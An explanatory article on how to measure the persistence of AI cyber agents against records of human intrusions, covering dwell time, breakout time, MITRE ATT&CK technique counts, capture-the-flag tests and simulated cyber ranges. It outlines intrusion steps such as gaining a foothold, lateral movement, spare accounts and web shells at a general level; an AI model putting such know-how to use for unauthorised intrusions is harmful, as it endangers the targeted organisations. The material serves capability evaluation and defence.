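# Measuring the persistence of AI cyber agents against records of human intrusions

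## What persistence means and what would have to be measured

In a computer intrusion, someone enters an organisation's network without permission and works there towards a goal, most often to steal data or lock it up for ransom. People have always done this with the help of software. AI models can now do a good part of it unaided, and governments, laboratories and security companies want to know how they compare with human intruders. It is fairly easy to test whether an intruder can break into a single machine, but harder to measure whether it can then stay in, reach other machines, and carry on when something goes wrong. Security specialists call much of this "persistence", though they do not always mean the same thing by it.

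### From foothold to goal

Suppose an intruder wants a building firm's payroll records. The intruder phones an office assistant, pretends to be from the IT department, and gets the password to the assistant's laptop. The laptop is now the intruder's foothold, the first machine or account they control inside the network.

The laptop holds no payroll data, so the intruder checks which other machines it can reach and who manages them. It finds a note in a shared folder with an administrator's password that works on the file server. Moving from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network is called lateral movement. Along the way, the intruder creates a spare account in case the assistant changes the password. It finds the payroll records on the file server and copies them out, which achieves the operation's goal.

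Intruders usually need more hops in a real network than in this one. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, says that lateral movement often involves going through several systems and accounts to reach the objective. Some intruders install their own remote-access software. Others log in with stolen passwords and use the tools already on the machines, which is harder to spot.

A common model of a whole intrusion is the Cyber Kill Chain, which has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious file or message), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, by Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, says that exploitation produces the foothold, installation and command and control then give the intruder a lasting channel into the network, and lateral movement follows. They argue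 that most of an attacker's labour and time falls after the foothold, because the intruder has to explore an unfamiliar network with limited means. They base the share of labour on a single 2016 study by the company SmokeScreen, so the exact proportion is doubtful. The general point still matters for testing, because a test that stops at the foothold leaves out everything that happens inside the network.

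### Three meanings of persistence

In the narrow technical sense, persistence means keeping a way into a compromised system through restarts, password changes or clean-up. MITRE, a US non-profit whose vocabulary much of the field uses, defines the term this way in its *Persistence* entry. The spare account at the building firm is an example.

People also call intruders persistent when they stay for a long time. Dwell time measures this. Google Cloud, which owns the incident-response company Mandiant, defines it as the period from compromise to detection. In everyday speech, a persistent person is one who does not give up. Perseverance in this sense means continuing towards a goal with a changed approach after attempts have failed. A program that sends the same rejected password ten thousand times is not persevering, because it never changes its approach.

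An intruder can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, the building firm's intruder might plant spare accounts on four machines within an hour, in a burst of activity that gives the break-in away by the next morning. The IT staff reset the assistant's password and wipe the laptop, but by lunchtime the intruder is back through an account they overlooked. The intruder has maintained access very well, but the dwell time is only one day because the break-in was discovered so quickly.

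A more cautious intruder might read the assistant's e-mail for five months using only the stolen password, and try the file server just once, without success. This intruder has a very long dwell time but shows almost no perseverance, and a routine password change at any point would have ended the access. Or the intruder might fail at the file server, try the administrator's account, hunt for a backup copy of the records, and then call the help desk posing as the administrator. That takes perseverance, but the operation still ends if the assistant shuts the laptop down at five o'clock and the intruder has prepared no second way in.

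Real intruders differ along these lines too. Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting arm, reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the pace of intrusions diverged clearly in 2025, with criminal groups seeking immediate impact and espionage groups and insiders seeking long, hidden stays. A single average, such as the median dwell time of 14 days in Mandiant's cases, combines both patterns. Kutscher also uses "extreme persistence" both for malware that survives clean-up and restarts and for stays of more than a year, which shows how easily the two meanings can be confused. They occurred together in those cases, but they may not in an AI agent.

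Each meaning needs its own kind of measurement:

- To measure maintained access, someone has to interrupt it. The tester restarts the machine, changes the password or removes the malware, and then checks whether the intruder can still get in.
- Dwell time needs a defender, because without one there is no detection and so no end date. It also depends on the defender as much as on the intruder. The patient reader of e-mail might last a week at a firm that checks its login records. And detection cuts many operations short: Missotten and colleagues point out that many intruders fail to reach their objective before the defenders find them, so recorded stays understate the time those intruders would have needed.
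- Perseverance needs failures, a record of what the intruder did after each one, and some rule for telling a new approach from the old one tried again.

Breakout time belongs beside these measures, though it measures speed. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) defines it as the time between initial access and lateral movement to another system. At the building firm, it would run from the laptop login to the file server login. A short breakout time leaves defenders little time to react, but it does not indicate whether the intruder could have kept access for a month.

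### How MITRE ATT&CK sorts what intruders do

To compare intrusions, analysts need common names for what intruders do. Most take them from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour. MITRE began it in 2013 to document what intruders did after getting into Windows networks, and the first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. According to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026), the current version for enterprise networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

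A tactic is an aim, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls these the "why" and the "how". A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique, and a procedure is the specific form a technique took in a real case. For example, "Persistence" is a tactic, scheduling a program to start automatically is a technique, and the exact way one espionage group did this on one network is a procedure.

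Most of the building-firm story fits into MITRE's list of tactics. The phone call and first login are Initial Access, the looking around is Discovery, and getting the administrator's password is Credential Access. Moving to the file server is Lateral Movement, taking the records is Exfiltration, and the spare account is Persistence.

The catalogue gives no timings, however. Its tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not include all of them, so readers cannot infer how long an intrusion lasted from a list of its techniques. Of the three meanings of persistence, only maintained access has its own tactic. The Stealth tactic is relevant to dwell time, since hiding well delays detection, but it includes no dates. No tactic covers recovery from failure.

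Counting techniques also takes care, because MITRE's catalogue can list one technique under several tactics (MITRE, 2020). An intruder may log in with a stolen password to enter, to stay or to move, so a tally of "Persistence techniques" can include actions taken for another reason. The tactics themselves also change. In April 2026, MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), so counts from earlier years are not exactly comparable with new ones.

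### Agents and the tests they sit

An agent is an AI model running in software that lets it issue commands, read the results and continue without human input. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a typical set-up in its experiments with attacking and defending agents. The attacking agent repeatedly observes, plans and acts. It fully controls one machine of its own and knows the address of the entry point to the target network, but it has no map of that network and no passwords for it. It has to find out the rest for itself, much as the intruder at the building firm did.

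For several years, the standard test for such agents has been the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a short hacking exercise that began as a competitive game for people. To solve it, the agent or person must find and return the flag, a string of characters hidden on a vulnerable server. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on building tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Ghanem (2025) explains that CTFs are appealing because a computer can grade the answer by comparing two strings, and because public competitions provide human solving times for free.

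A CTF score doesn't measure persistence in any of the three senses. The task ends when the agent finds the flag, and nobody restarts the server or changes a password in the meantime, so the agent never has to maintain access. There is rarely a defender, and without one there is no dwell time. The score doesn't measure perseverance either, because it is pass or fail. An agent that finds the flag at once scores the same as one that first works through thirty dead ends. The transcript does record failed attempts, and Ghanem describes graders who read transcripts or award partial credit at checkpoints. Even so, the typical CTF has few false trails for an agent to follow and recover from.

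Small scale is a further obstacle. Ghanem says a typical CTF has at most a handful of containers (software compartments that stand in for separate machines), all visible to one another, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. Missotten and colleagues add that many benchmarks not built as CTFs also use a single machine or an isolated service, which rules out realistic lateral movement. CTF designers also make their targets vulnerable on purpose and often leave hints, and published solutions can end up in a model's training data. Ghanem regards most of these shortcomings as conventions of the format rather than inherent limits. A designer could add a monitor or decoy machines, but AISI found that at that point it made more sense to build something else from scratch.

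AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines where an attack of many steps can be run and scored. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called "The Last Ones", which imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. For Ghanem, the important feature is a layout complicated enough that the agent has to backtrack and use in one part of the network what it learned in another. Such a layout at least makes it possible to observe perseverance.

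Ranges also have gaps. Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI's ranges assumed the intruder had already got in. This suits a study of what happens after the foothold, but it doesn't test whether an agent can gain one. In April 2026 AISI wrote that its ranges still lacked active defenders and imposed no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests that include active defenders.

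How long an agent can keep going in any of these tests depends on its token budget. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and the budget is the number a model may use in one attempt. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for its easier CTFs, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for its ranges. The budget limits an agent roughly as working hours limit a person, except that the experimenter sets it. An agent that stops short of the goal may have given up or run out of tokens, and a bigger budget fixes only the second problem. AISI expects its agents to get further with more than 100 million tokens.

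A model's memory is a separate limit. Missotten and colleagues describe an agent that finds a password early and needs it many steps later, by which time the accumulated text may exceed what the model can take in at once. Such an agent can lose track of what it found even with plenty of budget left.

### The evidence available

Five kinds of evidence bear on the comparison between agents and people, and they were not made to fit together.

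Incident records, the files of companies that investigate break-ins, can show how long real intruders stayed and how fast they moved. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), for example, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigation in a single year. But these records cover only intrusions that somebody discovered, and the start date is often uncertain. Mandiant notes that many organisations keep their logs for 90 days, so when an intruder has been inside for a year, the traces of the first entry are gone. Some intruders also erase logs.

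Technique counts can show which methods, including those for keeping access, appear most often in reported intrusions. MITRE's catalogue is based mainly on public reports, and MITRE acknowledges that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. A method that victims prefer not to discuss, or that investigators fail to notice, will look rarer than it is.

Simulated networks can show how far an agent gets under conditions that other researchers can reproduce, as *AgentCyberRange* (2026) argues. More realistic tests are harder to reproduce. Missotten and colleagues observe that a campaign lasting months is hard to repeat, and that chance in both the model and the environment can make the results of identical runs differ widely. Test designers therefore compromise, usually by using shorter attacks and simpler networks.

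Observed attackers are people or agents whose actions researchers record as they work. These records can show what an intruder does after a failed attempt, whereas investigators who arrive weeks later see mainly the steps that left traces. The records are therefore the most direct evidence on perseverance, but they come from a setting that researchers have arranged.

Case reports of real intrusions run by agents can show that something has happened outside the laboratory at least once, but not how often it happens. Such reports are recent. Kutscher wrote in 2026 that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. By October 2026, MITRE had added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to its catalogue of campaigns.

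## How long human intruders stay and how fast they move

Companies that investigate break-ins work backwards from the discovery, through logs and leftover files, to the earliest sign of the intruder. Several publish yearly statistics. The published times range from 22 seconds to more than a year, partly because intruders differ and partly because the companies measure different intervals.

### Dwell time in Mandiant's cases

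Mandiant has published an annual report on its cases for 17 years. In the latest edition, which covers targeted attacks in 2025, the median dwell time (the time from first compromise to detection) was 14 days, up from 11 days in 2024.

Mandiant has given two explanations for the rise. Kutscher attributes it to growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences, while Mandiant's report points to the mix of cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8% the year before, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Espionage cases and cases involving North Korean IT workers each had a median dwell time of 122 days. If intruders who stay for months account for a larger share of cases, the overall median can rise even if no type of intruder has become better at hiding. To show growing sophistication, Mandiant would have to compare dwell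 times within the same type of case, such as espionage in 2024 and 2025.

The North Korean cases are hard to compare with the rest. These workers get remote jobs under false identities, so the employer gives them an account. Their dwell time is how long the employer took to realise whom it had hired, which has little to do with breaking in or with keeping access while someone tries to end it.

The longest stays in the report involve BRICKSTORM, a backdoor, which is malicious software that gives an intruder a private way in. Intruders installed it on network appliances, a category that includes routers and the gateways staff use to connect from home. These appliances usually cannot run endpoint detection and response software (EDR), which looks for signs of attack on each machine and can block or isolate it. The intruders stayed for 393 days on average. This figure is not directly comparable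 with the 122-day median for espionage, because a few stays of several years can raise an average much more than a median.

How an intrusion is discovered also affects what its dwell time means. In 2025, victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14%. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock up or steal data and demand payment, the attackers announced themselves 44% of the time.

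When a ransom note ends the stay, the dwell time is the time the criminals needed to finish. A more capable gang would finish sooner and have a shorter dwell time, while a more capable spy would go unnoticed for longer and have a longer one. The overall median mixes the two, so a change in it does not show whether intruders have become more capable.

### Seven invented intrusions

Suppose intruders break into seven firms and stay for 2, 5, 9, 14, 60, 150 and 460 days. The median is the middle value, 14 days. The mean is the total of 700 days divided by seven, or 100 days, though no intruder stayed close to 100 days. The longest stay accounts for 460 of the 700 days. If it had lasted 1,000 days, the mean would have risen to about 177 days and the median would still have been 14.

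Now suppose that the two intruders who stayed longest took what they wanted and left without anyone ever noticing. Those two firms never call an investigator, so the records contain only the stays of 2, 5, 9, 14 and 60 days. The median drops by about a third, to 9 days, and the mean by more than 80%, to 18 days, even though the intruders behaved exactly as before.

Better detection can then make the figures look worse. If someone at the sixth firm had spotted the intruder on day 150, the records would hold six cases, with a median of 11.5 days and a mean of 40. The figures would have risen because a defender caught an intruder who would otherwise have escaped notice, but a reader might conclude that intruders had learned to stay longer. Some of Mandiant's rise from 11 to 14 days could have happened this way, but we can't tell from the two medians alone.

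Undetected intrusions, which are missing from the records, can be short as well as long. A thief who copies a mailbox in four minutes and never returns may go unnoticed, and if many such thefts are missing, the recorded stays will be longer on average than the real ones. For espionage, the recorded stays are probably too short, because the groups that try hardest to hide also want to stay.

Errors in the start date also tend to make the recorded stay too short. In the example, a firm that keeps its logs for 90 days and has no other evidence might record the 150-day stay as 90 days.

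### Speed after the first foothold

Dwell time does not show what the intruder was doing during the stay. Other measures record how long particular steps take, and these steps have become very short.

The average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, according to CrowdStrike (2026), and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one case the intruder began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. CrowdStrike describes the average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies that the average time fell by roughly 40%, from about 48 minutes.

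Breakout time can be recorded only for intruders who reach a second machine. Suppose three intruders would do so after 10, 30 and 200 minutes, but a defender removes anyone still on the first machine after an hour. The slowest intruder is left out of the statistics, so the recorded average is 20 minutes instead of 80. CrowdStrike sells monitoring and hunts for intruders on its customers' systems, so its figures may well contain some of this effect. If they do, faster defenders would lower the recorded average even if intruders moved no faster.

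Some of the quickest thefts on record have no breakout time because the intruders did not need lateral movement. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, describes a criminal group that phones employees and takes over their single sign-on accounts, the logins that open many online services at once. The group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

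Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, measures the time from initial access to data theft. Its *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), based on more than 750 incidents, gives this time as 72 minutes "in the fastest cases". The company's announcement, as it appears in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), specifies that the fastest 25% of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier. SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* also gives the share as 25%.

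The 72-minute figure most naturally means that a quarter of the intrusions took that long or less. That would be about 190 cases if every incident involved data theft, and fewer if some did not. The other three quarters took longer, but the figure doesn't show whether the typical case took two hours or two weeks. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* reported 72 minutes as if it applied to all the cases.

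Sophos, another security company, measures how long intruders take to reach Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions in many company networks. An intruder who controls it can reach most of the rest of the network. The median time from initial access was 3.4 hours in Sophos's 2026 report, which analysed over 600 incidents, according to Tech Economy. The previous year's median was 11 hours, according to SecurityBrief UK, though that figure measured the time to the first attempt on Active Directory. These times are consistent with CrowdStrike's much shorter 29 minutes, since an intruder can often move to a neighbouring machine well before finding a way into Active Directory.

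The shortest time is the hand-off between criminal groups that divide the work. One group gets into many networks by crude means, such as malicious advertisements or fake browser updates, and a second group uses that access for ransomware or another serious attack. The median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

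Twenty-two seconds is too short for anyone to advertise, sell and hand over a stolen login. Mandiant explains that the first group now works directly with the second and installs its partner's malware or hidden channel during the initial infection, so the second group can begin whenever it likes. The 22 seconds are therefore mostly the running time of software that the two groups arranged beforehand, and people make their decisions before or after it runs. The 27-second breakout may also be mostly automated, since a person typing commands could hardly look around and choose a target in that time.

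The 2025 records complicate the idea of a human baseline because they already include people working with some help from AI. Palo Alto Networks attributes the shorter times to AI, which its investigators saw intruders use for reconnaissance, phishing, writing scripts and running operations. CrowdStrike also links the faster breakouts to AI. Neither company's headline figures separate intruders who used AI from those who did not, so researchers cannot tell from them how much of the change AI caused. CrowdStrike's threat-hunting reports also used to cover only intrusions in which a person typed the commands, but the 2026 edition adds automated attacks. Researchers who want the speed of people alone may have to use older records, from when networks and defences were different.

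### A decade of state-linked campaigns

Company reports usually cover one year and one firm's customers. Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues (2025) covered a decade in *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats*. "Advanced persistent threat" is the industry's term for a covert, long-term attack, typically by a state-sponsored group. The researchers gathered 2,563 technical reports from three public collections covering 2014 to 2023. After removing 1,003 duplicates and 51 general surveys of trends, they had 1,509 reports on individual attacks, totaling 24,215 pages.

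A small team could not read all of that closely, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, answer set questions about each report. They compared its answers to three of the questions with their own reading of about 120 reports. The model's answers were right 94% of the time on average, and it found 87% of the information in the reports. Neither figure covers durations, which the researchers checked by hand. Checking the durations the model found would catch its mistakes, but not necessarily the dates it missed.

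A usable duration was available for only 235 reports, 15.6% of the total. Half of those campaigns lasted 137 days or less. The shortest lasted one day and the longest 1,766 days, nearly five years. The results show that 137 days is the median, although the paper's introduction calls it the average. The mean is almost certainly higher, because a few campaigns lasted more than four years.

The researchers measured each campaign from its earliest known activity to its latest. Where a report gave only the month, they assumed the 15th, and where it gave only the year, they left the case out. The longest campaign, an espionage operation called Project Sauron, ran from June 2011 to April 2016. Counting from the 15th of each month gives exactly 1,766 days, so the figure's precision seems to come from the rule. The true length could be a month longer or shorter, which is a small error over five years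 but a large one for a brief campaign. A campaign reported as running from "March to April" is counted as 31 days, whether it lasted two days or two months.

A campaign can also span many networks, so its length doesn't show how long the intruders stayed in any one of them. Project Sauron, for example, had targets in Russia, Iran, Rwanda and Italy. In a campaign of 1,766 days, or nearly five years, a group could break into a new organisation every month and lose access to each within a week, or it could stay in a single ministry the whole time. The 137-day median therefore does not confirm Mandiant's 122 days for espionage, even though the numbers are close.

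The one-day case was an attack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde that led to a shutdown on 8 April 2015. The recorded duration covers the day the damage became visible. Earlier preparation inside the network would count only if the technical report had dated it.

Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues acknowledge that different organisations publish conflicting timelines, that victims and governments may withhold dates, and that it is hard to know whether the last recorded activity was the last. The 235 dated reports may also not resemble the other 1,274, because investigators can date a campaign when it left plenty of evidence, and the stealthiest groups try not to leave any. The study is good evidence that state-linked operations often go on for months and sometimes for years, but weaker evidence for any exact figure that someone might set as a target for an agent.

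### When each clock starts and stops

| Measure | Starts | Stops | Figure | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dwell time (Mandiant) | Compromise | Detection | Median 14 days | Targeted attacks, 2025 |
| Hand-off time (Mandiant) | First group's access | Second group's access | Median 22 seconds | Intrusions passed between groups, 2025 |
| Breakout time (CrowdStrike) | Initial access | Lateral movement | Average 29 minutes | Criminal intrusions, 2025 |
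| Time to data theft (KBI.Media) | Initial access | Data leaves the network | 72 minutes for the fastest quarter | Unit 42's cases, October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Time to Active Directory (Tech Economy) | Initial access | Intruder reaches the directory server | Median 3.4 hours | Sophos's cases, 2026 report |
| Campaign duration (Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues) | Earliest known activity | Latest known activity | Median 137 days | 235 dated reports, 2014 to 2023 |

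The four measures of speed each end when the intruder does something, so they are easier than dwell time to reproduce in a test without a defender. For example, a tester can record when an agent first reaches a second machine. But the comparison with people would be rough, because the human times come from networks where somebody may have been watching and an intruder may have slowed down to avoid attention.

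Companies' figures would differ even if they all used the same definitions, because their customers differ. For example, the dwell time Sophos reported fell from four days to two in its 2025 report, and SecurityBrief UK attributes the fall to the inclusion of cases from the company's managed detection and response service. Sophos constantly monitors the networks of customers who buy that service, so it finds intruders sooner than owners who call for help only after their files are locked. The drop therefore came from adding better-defended victims to the sample, and could have happened without any change in intruders' behavior.

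The same difference probably explains why Mandiant's median is 14 days and Sophos's is two. Mandiant's sample contains a good deal of espionage, and many of its clients learn of the break-in from somebody else. The gap between the medians doesn't show that Mandiant's clients attract better intruders.

The start of an intrusion can also be unclear when criminals divide the work. If one group breaks in and another takes over eight hours later, an investigator could reasonably count from either moment. The choice makes little difference to a dwell time of two weeks, but it could turn a breakout time of half an hour into one of more than eight hours.

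### Whether dwell time measures the intruder

A long dwell time is some evidence of a capable intruder. The median espionage case lasts almost nine times as long as the median across all of Mandiant's cases, and hiding on a device that cannot run EDR is the intruder's choice. But measuring how much of the dwell time is due to the intruder would require comparing the same intruder against different defenders.

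CISA came close to doing this in two exercises that it published together in August 2026. Its red team, specialists who attack consenting organisations to test them, worked on both targets at the same time and used what CISA called "similar tradecraft". Organisation A provides government services, and Organisation B is in the water sector.

At Organisation A, the team found a web application that still used its default passwords. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), this let the team send deceptive e-mails from an internal address and gain access to four workstations. It then took control of the domain, the system of accounts that governs the whole network, and reached sensitive business systems and cloud services. The team could tell that nobody was stopping it because it was reading the security staff's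 e-mail.

*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the detection software at Organisation A worked, but staff did not act on its low- and medium-severity alerts about the intrusion. The alerts were hard to pick out among thousands of false alarms, some of them rated more severe. Staff investigated one genuine alert about a management server, but they could not work out who owned the server and dismissed the alert as a false positive. The organisation had several security teams with separate tools and no shared view. It also had no written procedure for escalating problems, so analysts tended to wait when they were unsure.

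At Organisation B, three employees clicked on a malicious link. The security team isolated their workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes, before the intruders could spread.

Suppose an analyst compiled dwell times from the intrusions that these two defenders detected. Organisation B would supply three stays of 20 minutes or less. Organisation A would supply none, because it learned of the attack only when CISA told it afterwards (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*). From these records, the red team would appear unable to stay in a network for half an hour, even though it had taken over all of Organisation A undetected.

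This was not a controlled experiment, since it covered only two organisations, both had asked for the test, and the testers got in differently at each. An e-mail from a colleague's address is more convincing than one from a stranger, which may have helped the testers at Organisation A. But this mainly affects whether an employee clicks, and employees clicked at both organisations. The difference came afterwards, when the software raised alerts at both but only one security team responded. CISA attributes the gap to people and processes.

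After Organisation B's staff had cut the team off, CISA's contacts inside the organisation gave the team access to an ordinary machine so that the exercise could continue. From that machine, the team found a readable password in a configuration file, took control of the domain, and reached sensitive systems and the cloud. The defenders noticed some unusual activity in the cloud, but only after the team had got in. They caught the team again at a gateway to the industrial control network and isolated it. The same defenders were very fast at the workstations but much slower elsewhere, so an intruder's dwell time at Organisation B would depend heavily on where the intruder landed.

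In an earlier exercise that fits this reading, CISA's red team broke into a US federal agency and went unnoticed for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. CISA measures the "potential dwell time" in such exercises to assess the defending organisation's security.

Real cases suggest that Organisation A was not unusual. Palo Alto Networks writes that in many of its investigations the evidence was in the logs during the attack, but defenders had to piece it together from disconnected sources. The company also found that misconfigured systems or gaps in security coverage materially helped the attacker in more than 90% of the incidents it investigated.

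For these reasons, comparing an agent's dwell time on one network with Mandiant's 14 days cannot show whether the agent is better or worse than a person. Both would have to face the same network and the same defenders. Such an exercise would also avoid two faults of the incident records, because testers know exactly when the intruder got in and can record an undetected intrusion as lasting at least as long as the test instead of leaving it out.

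## Which techniques human intruders use, and tests built on that record

Investigators and security companies also record the techniques intruders use inside a network, which dwell times and breakout times don't show. A test designer could use those records to choose tasks. If many intruders log in to a second machine with a stolen password, for instance, a test of agents should include that step. But the published rankings disagree about which techniques are common, largely because their compilers counted different things.

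### Techniques in investigated cases

Kutscher gives the percentage of Mandiant's 2025 investigations in which each technique appeared. The smallest percentages rise in steps of about 0.24 points, which implies roughly 412 investigations in total.

The most common technique was running commands or scripts through software already on the machine (45.9%). The next most common were collecting data in one place before stealing it (39.6%), searching files and folders (33.5%), and logging in to another machine through its ordinary remote-access features (30.6%), which MITRE calls "remote services".

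Remote services is also the leading technique for lateral movement, recorded in 30.6% of cases. The other four in Mandiant's appendix appeared in 6.3%, 1.0%, 0.5% and 0.2%. Investigators therefore recorded lateral movement in between 30.6% and 38.6% of cases, depending on how often intruders used more than one of the five techniques. In the other cases, the intruder may not have needed a second machine, defenders may have stepped in first, or the move may have left no trace.

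The most common technique for maintaining access was "external remote services" (23.8% of cases), or connecting through the gateways that let staff work from outside. Next were changing existing accounts (18.7%), using valid accounts (17.0%), and installing or altering a background service (16.7%). Web shells, which are small programs on a web server that accept an intruder's commands, appeared in 14.8% of cases. New accounts, like the spare one at the building firm, appeared in 10.2%.

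Adding these percentages would not give the share of intruders who tried to keep access, because one intruder may use several techniques. MITRE's tactics also overlap, and external remote services and valid accounts have the same percentages under Initial Access as under Persistence. A web shell or a new account is a clearer sign than either of these that an intruder tried to stay.

The ranking also changes from year to year. Encrypting a victim's data entered Mandiant's top ten for the first time in 2024 and dropped out in 2025. Kutscher attributes the drop to criminals turning from encryption to theft and extortion. A test that copied one year's table would soon be out of date.

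### Counting sightings instead of cases

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense runs a project called Sightings, which collects individual security events from companies and matches them to techniques. According to the center's *Key Results*, the second edition holds more than 1.6 million sightings from August 2021 to September 2023. The fifteen most common techniques account for 82% of them.

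Running commands or scripts ranks first here too, followed by disguising files, bringing in tools from outside, changing the Windows registry (a database of settings) and removing traces. Remote services ranks tenth. None of the top fifteen appears among the Persistence techniques in Mandiant's appendix. Scheduling a task to run automatically, a common way to keep access, ranked first in the project's earlier edition but then fell out of the top fifteen. Intruders still used it in 11.2% of Mandiant's 2025 cases.

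The unit of counting can reverse a ranking of techniques. Suppose, for example, that investigators examine break-ins at three firms. At the first, malicious software runs a script 390 times and creates one spare account. At each of the other two, the intruder creates one spare account and logs in to other machines a few times.

| Technique | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Share of incidents | Share of sightings |
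| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creating an account | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.75% |
| Logging in to another machine | 0 | 3 | 4 | 67% | 1.75% |
| Running a script | 390 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 97.5% |

Creating an account is the most common technique by share of incidents, and running a script is the least common. Ranking by share of sightings reverses the order. The share of incidents indicates how likely a defender is to meet a technique in the next break-in, while the share of sightings indicates which techniques will generate the most alerts.

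Counting sightings is especially misleading for maintained access, because an intruder may need to set it up only once. A spare account can be useful for months without producing another account-creation event. A test designer who chose tasks in proportion to sightings would therefore include many scripts and few spare accounts. Counting incidents hides how much an intruder used a technique, since one who tries a single remote login counts the same as one who logs in to 400 machines. Neither method shows whether the technique worked.

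### Malicious files and published campaigns

*The Red Report 2026* (2026), by the security company Picus, covers more than 1.1 million malicious files and the 15.5 million actions they performed. The most common technique was process injection, which means hiding code inside a program that is already running. Process injection appeared in only 1.0% of Mandiant's cases. The gap is less surprising because a sample of malicious files leaves out intruders who log in with stolen passwords and use the tools already there.

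Picus's top ten has no lateral movement technique. It has one entry from Mandiant's list of Persistence techniques, starting a program automatically when the machine boots or someone logs in, which ranks seventh. Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) reports that eight of the ten serve evasion and persistence, so most of the eight must be there for evasion. The 80% refers to this top ten, not to MITRE's whole catalogue as the headline suggests.

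For state-linked groups, the most careful count comes from Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*. They used more than 500 technical reports and blogs to build a hand-checked database of 86 groups and more than 350 campaigns from 2008 to 2020. For each campaign, they recorded how the attackers got in, which vulnerabilities they exploited and which software versions were affected. Most of the campaigns used publicly known vulnerabilities, contrary to common belief.

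The study focuses on initial access because its purpose was to find out how quickly companies need to update their software. It is good evidence about how these groups enter a network, but it can't show how often they maintain access or move laterally.

### What the counts leave out

These counts depend on somebody noticing the technique. Suppose intruders use two techniques equally often, and security software catches one 90% of the time and the other 10%. The first will look nine times as common. If the software gets better at catching the second, a reader may think intruders have changed their habits. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense warns that shifts in its data may reflect such changes in detection.

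The bias probably affects maintained access more than most other parts of an intrusion, since an intruder who wants to stay has a reason to choose methods that defenders can't see. Mandiant describes intruders who work from the software layer that runs an organisation's virtual machines. They can copy a machine's disk and extract the passwords without logging in to the machine, so the detection software on it records nothing.

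Labelling adds more errors. If an intruder uses a stolen account to run a script, one analyst may file the event under scripts and another under valid accounts. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Additional Analysis*, nearly 80% of the Sightings data had not been checked by a person, and about 90% of it came from Windows. Brazil and Argentina rank just behind the United States in the data, largely because one contributor does most of its business in South America. The Center's *Top 15 Techniques* attributes a surge in reports of registry changes at the start of 2023 to statistical noise.

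Written reports have a different bias, because analysts choose what to write about. They have more reason to report a secret vulnerability than another stolen password. Di Tizio and colleagues argue that the framing of individual reports can distort how people see the risk, and their finding about known vulnerabilities is an example. The Center was similarly surprised to find twice as many sightings in manufacturing as in any other sector. It had expected them to be spread evenly across industries or to peak in one that analysts often write about.

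Combining sources helps with some of this. Splunk's *Zoom. Enhance!* pooled Mandiant's reports, CISA's alerts, the Sightings data and a detection company's rankings for 2020 to 2022. But pooling can't reveal techniques that nobody reports. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 major industry sources and found that 36% of MITRE's techniques appeared in none of them. The reports alone can't show whether intruders rarely use those techniques or defenders rarely notice them.

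### Google DeepMind's framework

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to build a test of AI models from records of real attacks. They could use data that outsiders don't have.

They started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. The records appear to come mainly from state-linked groups using Google's own model, Gemini. These groups asked about published vulnerabilities, wrote more persuasive business emails, invented company profiles and looked for sensitive documents in large collections. Asking a model about a vulnerability is not an intrusion, so the records show what attackers wanted help with, but not how often a technique occurs in break-ins or whether the help was useful.

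Anthropic has since similarly analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarised what each account did and matched the summaries to MITRE's techniques. This analysis also measures how people use one company's models, and it leaves out misuse the company failed to notice.

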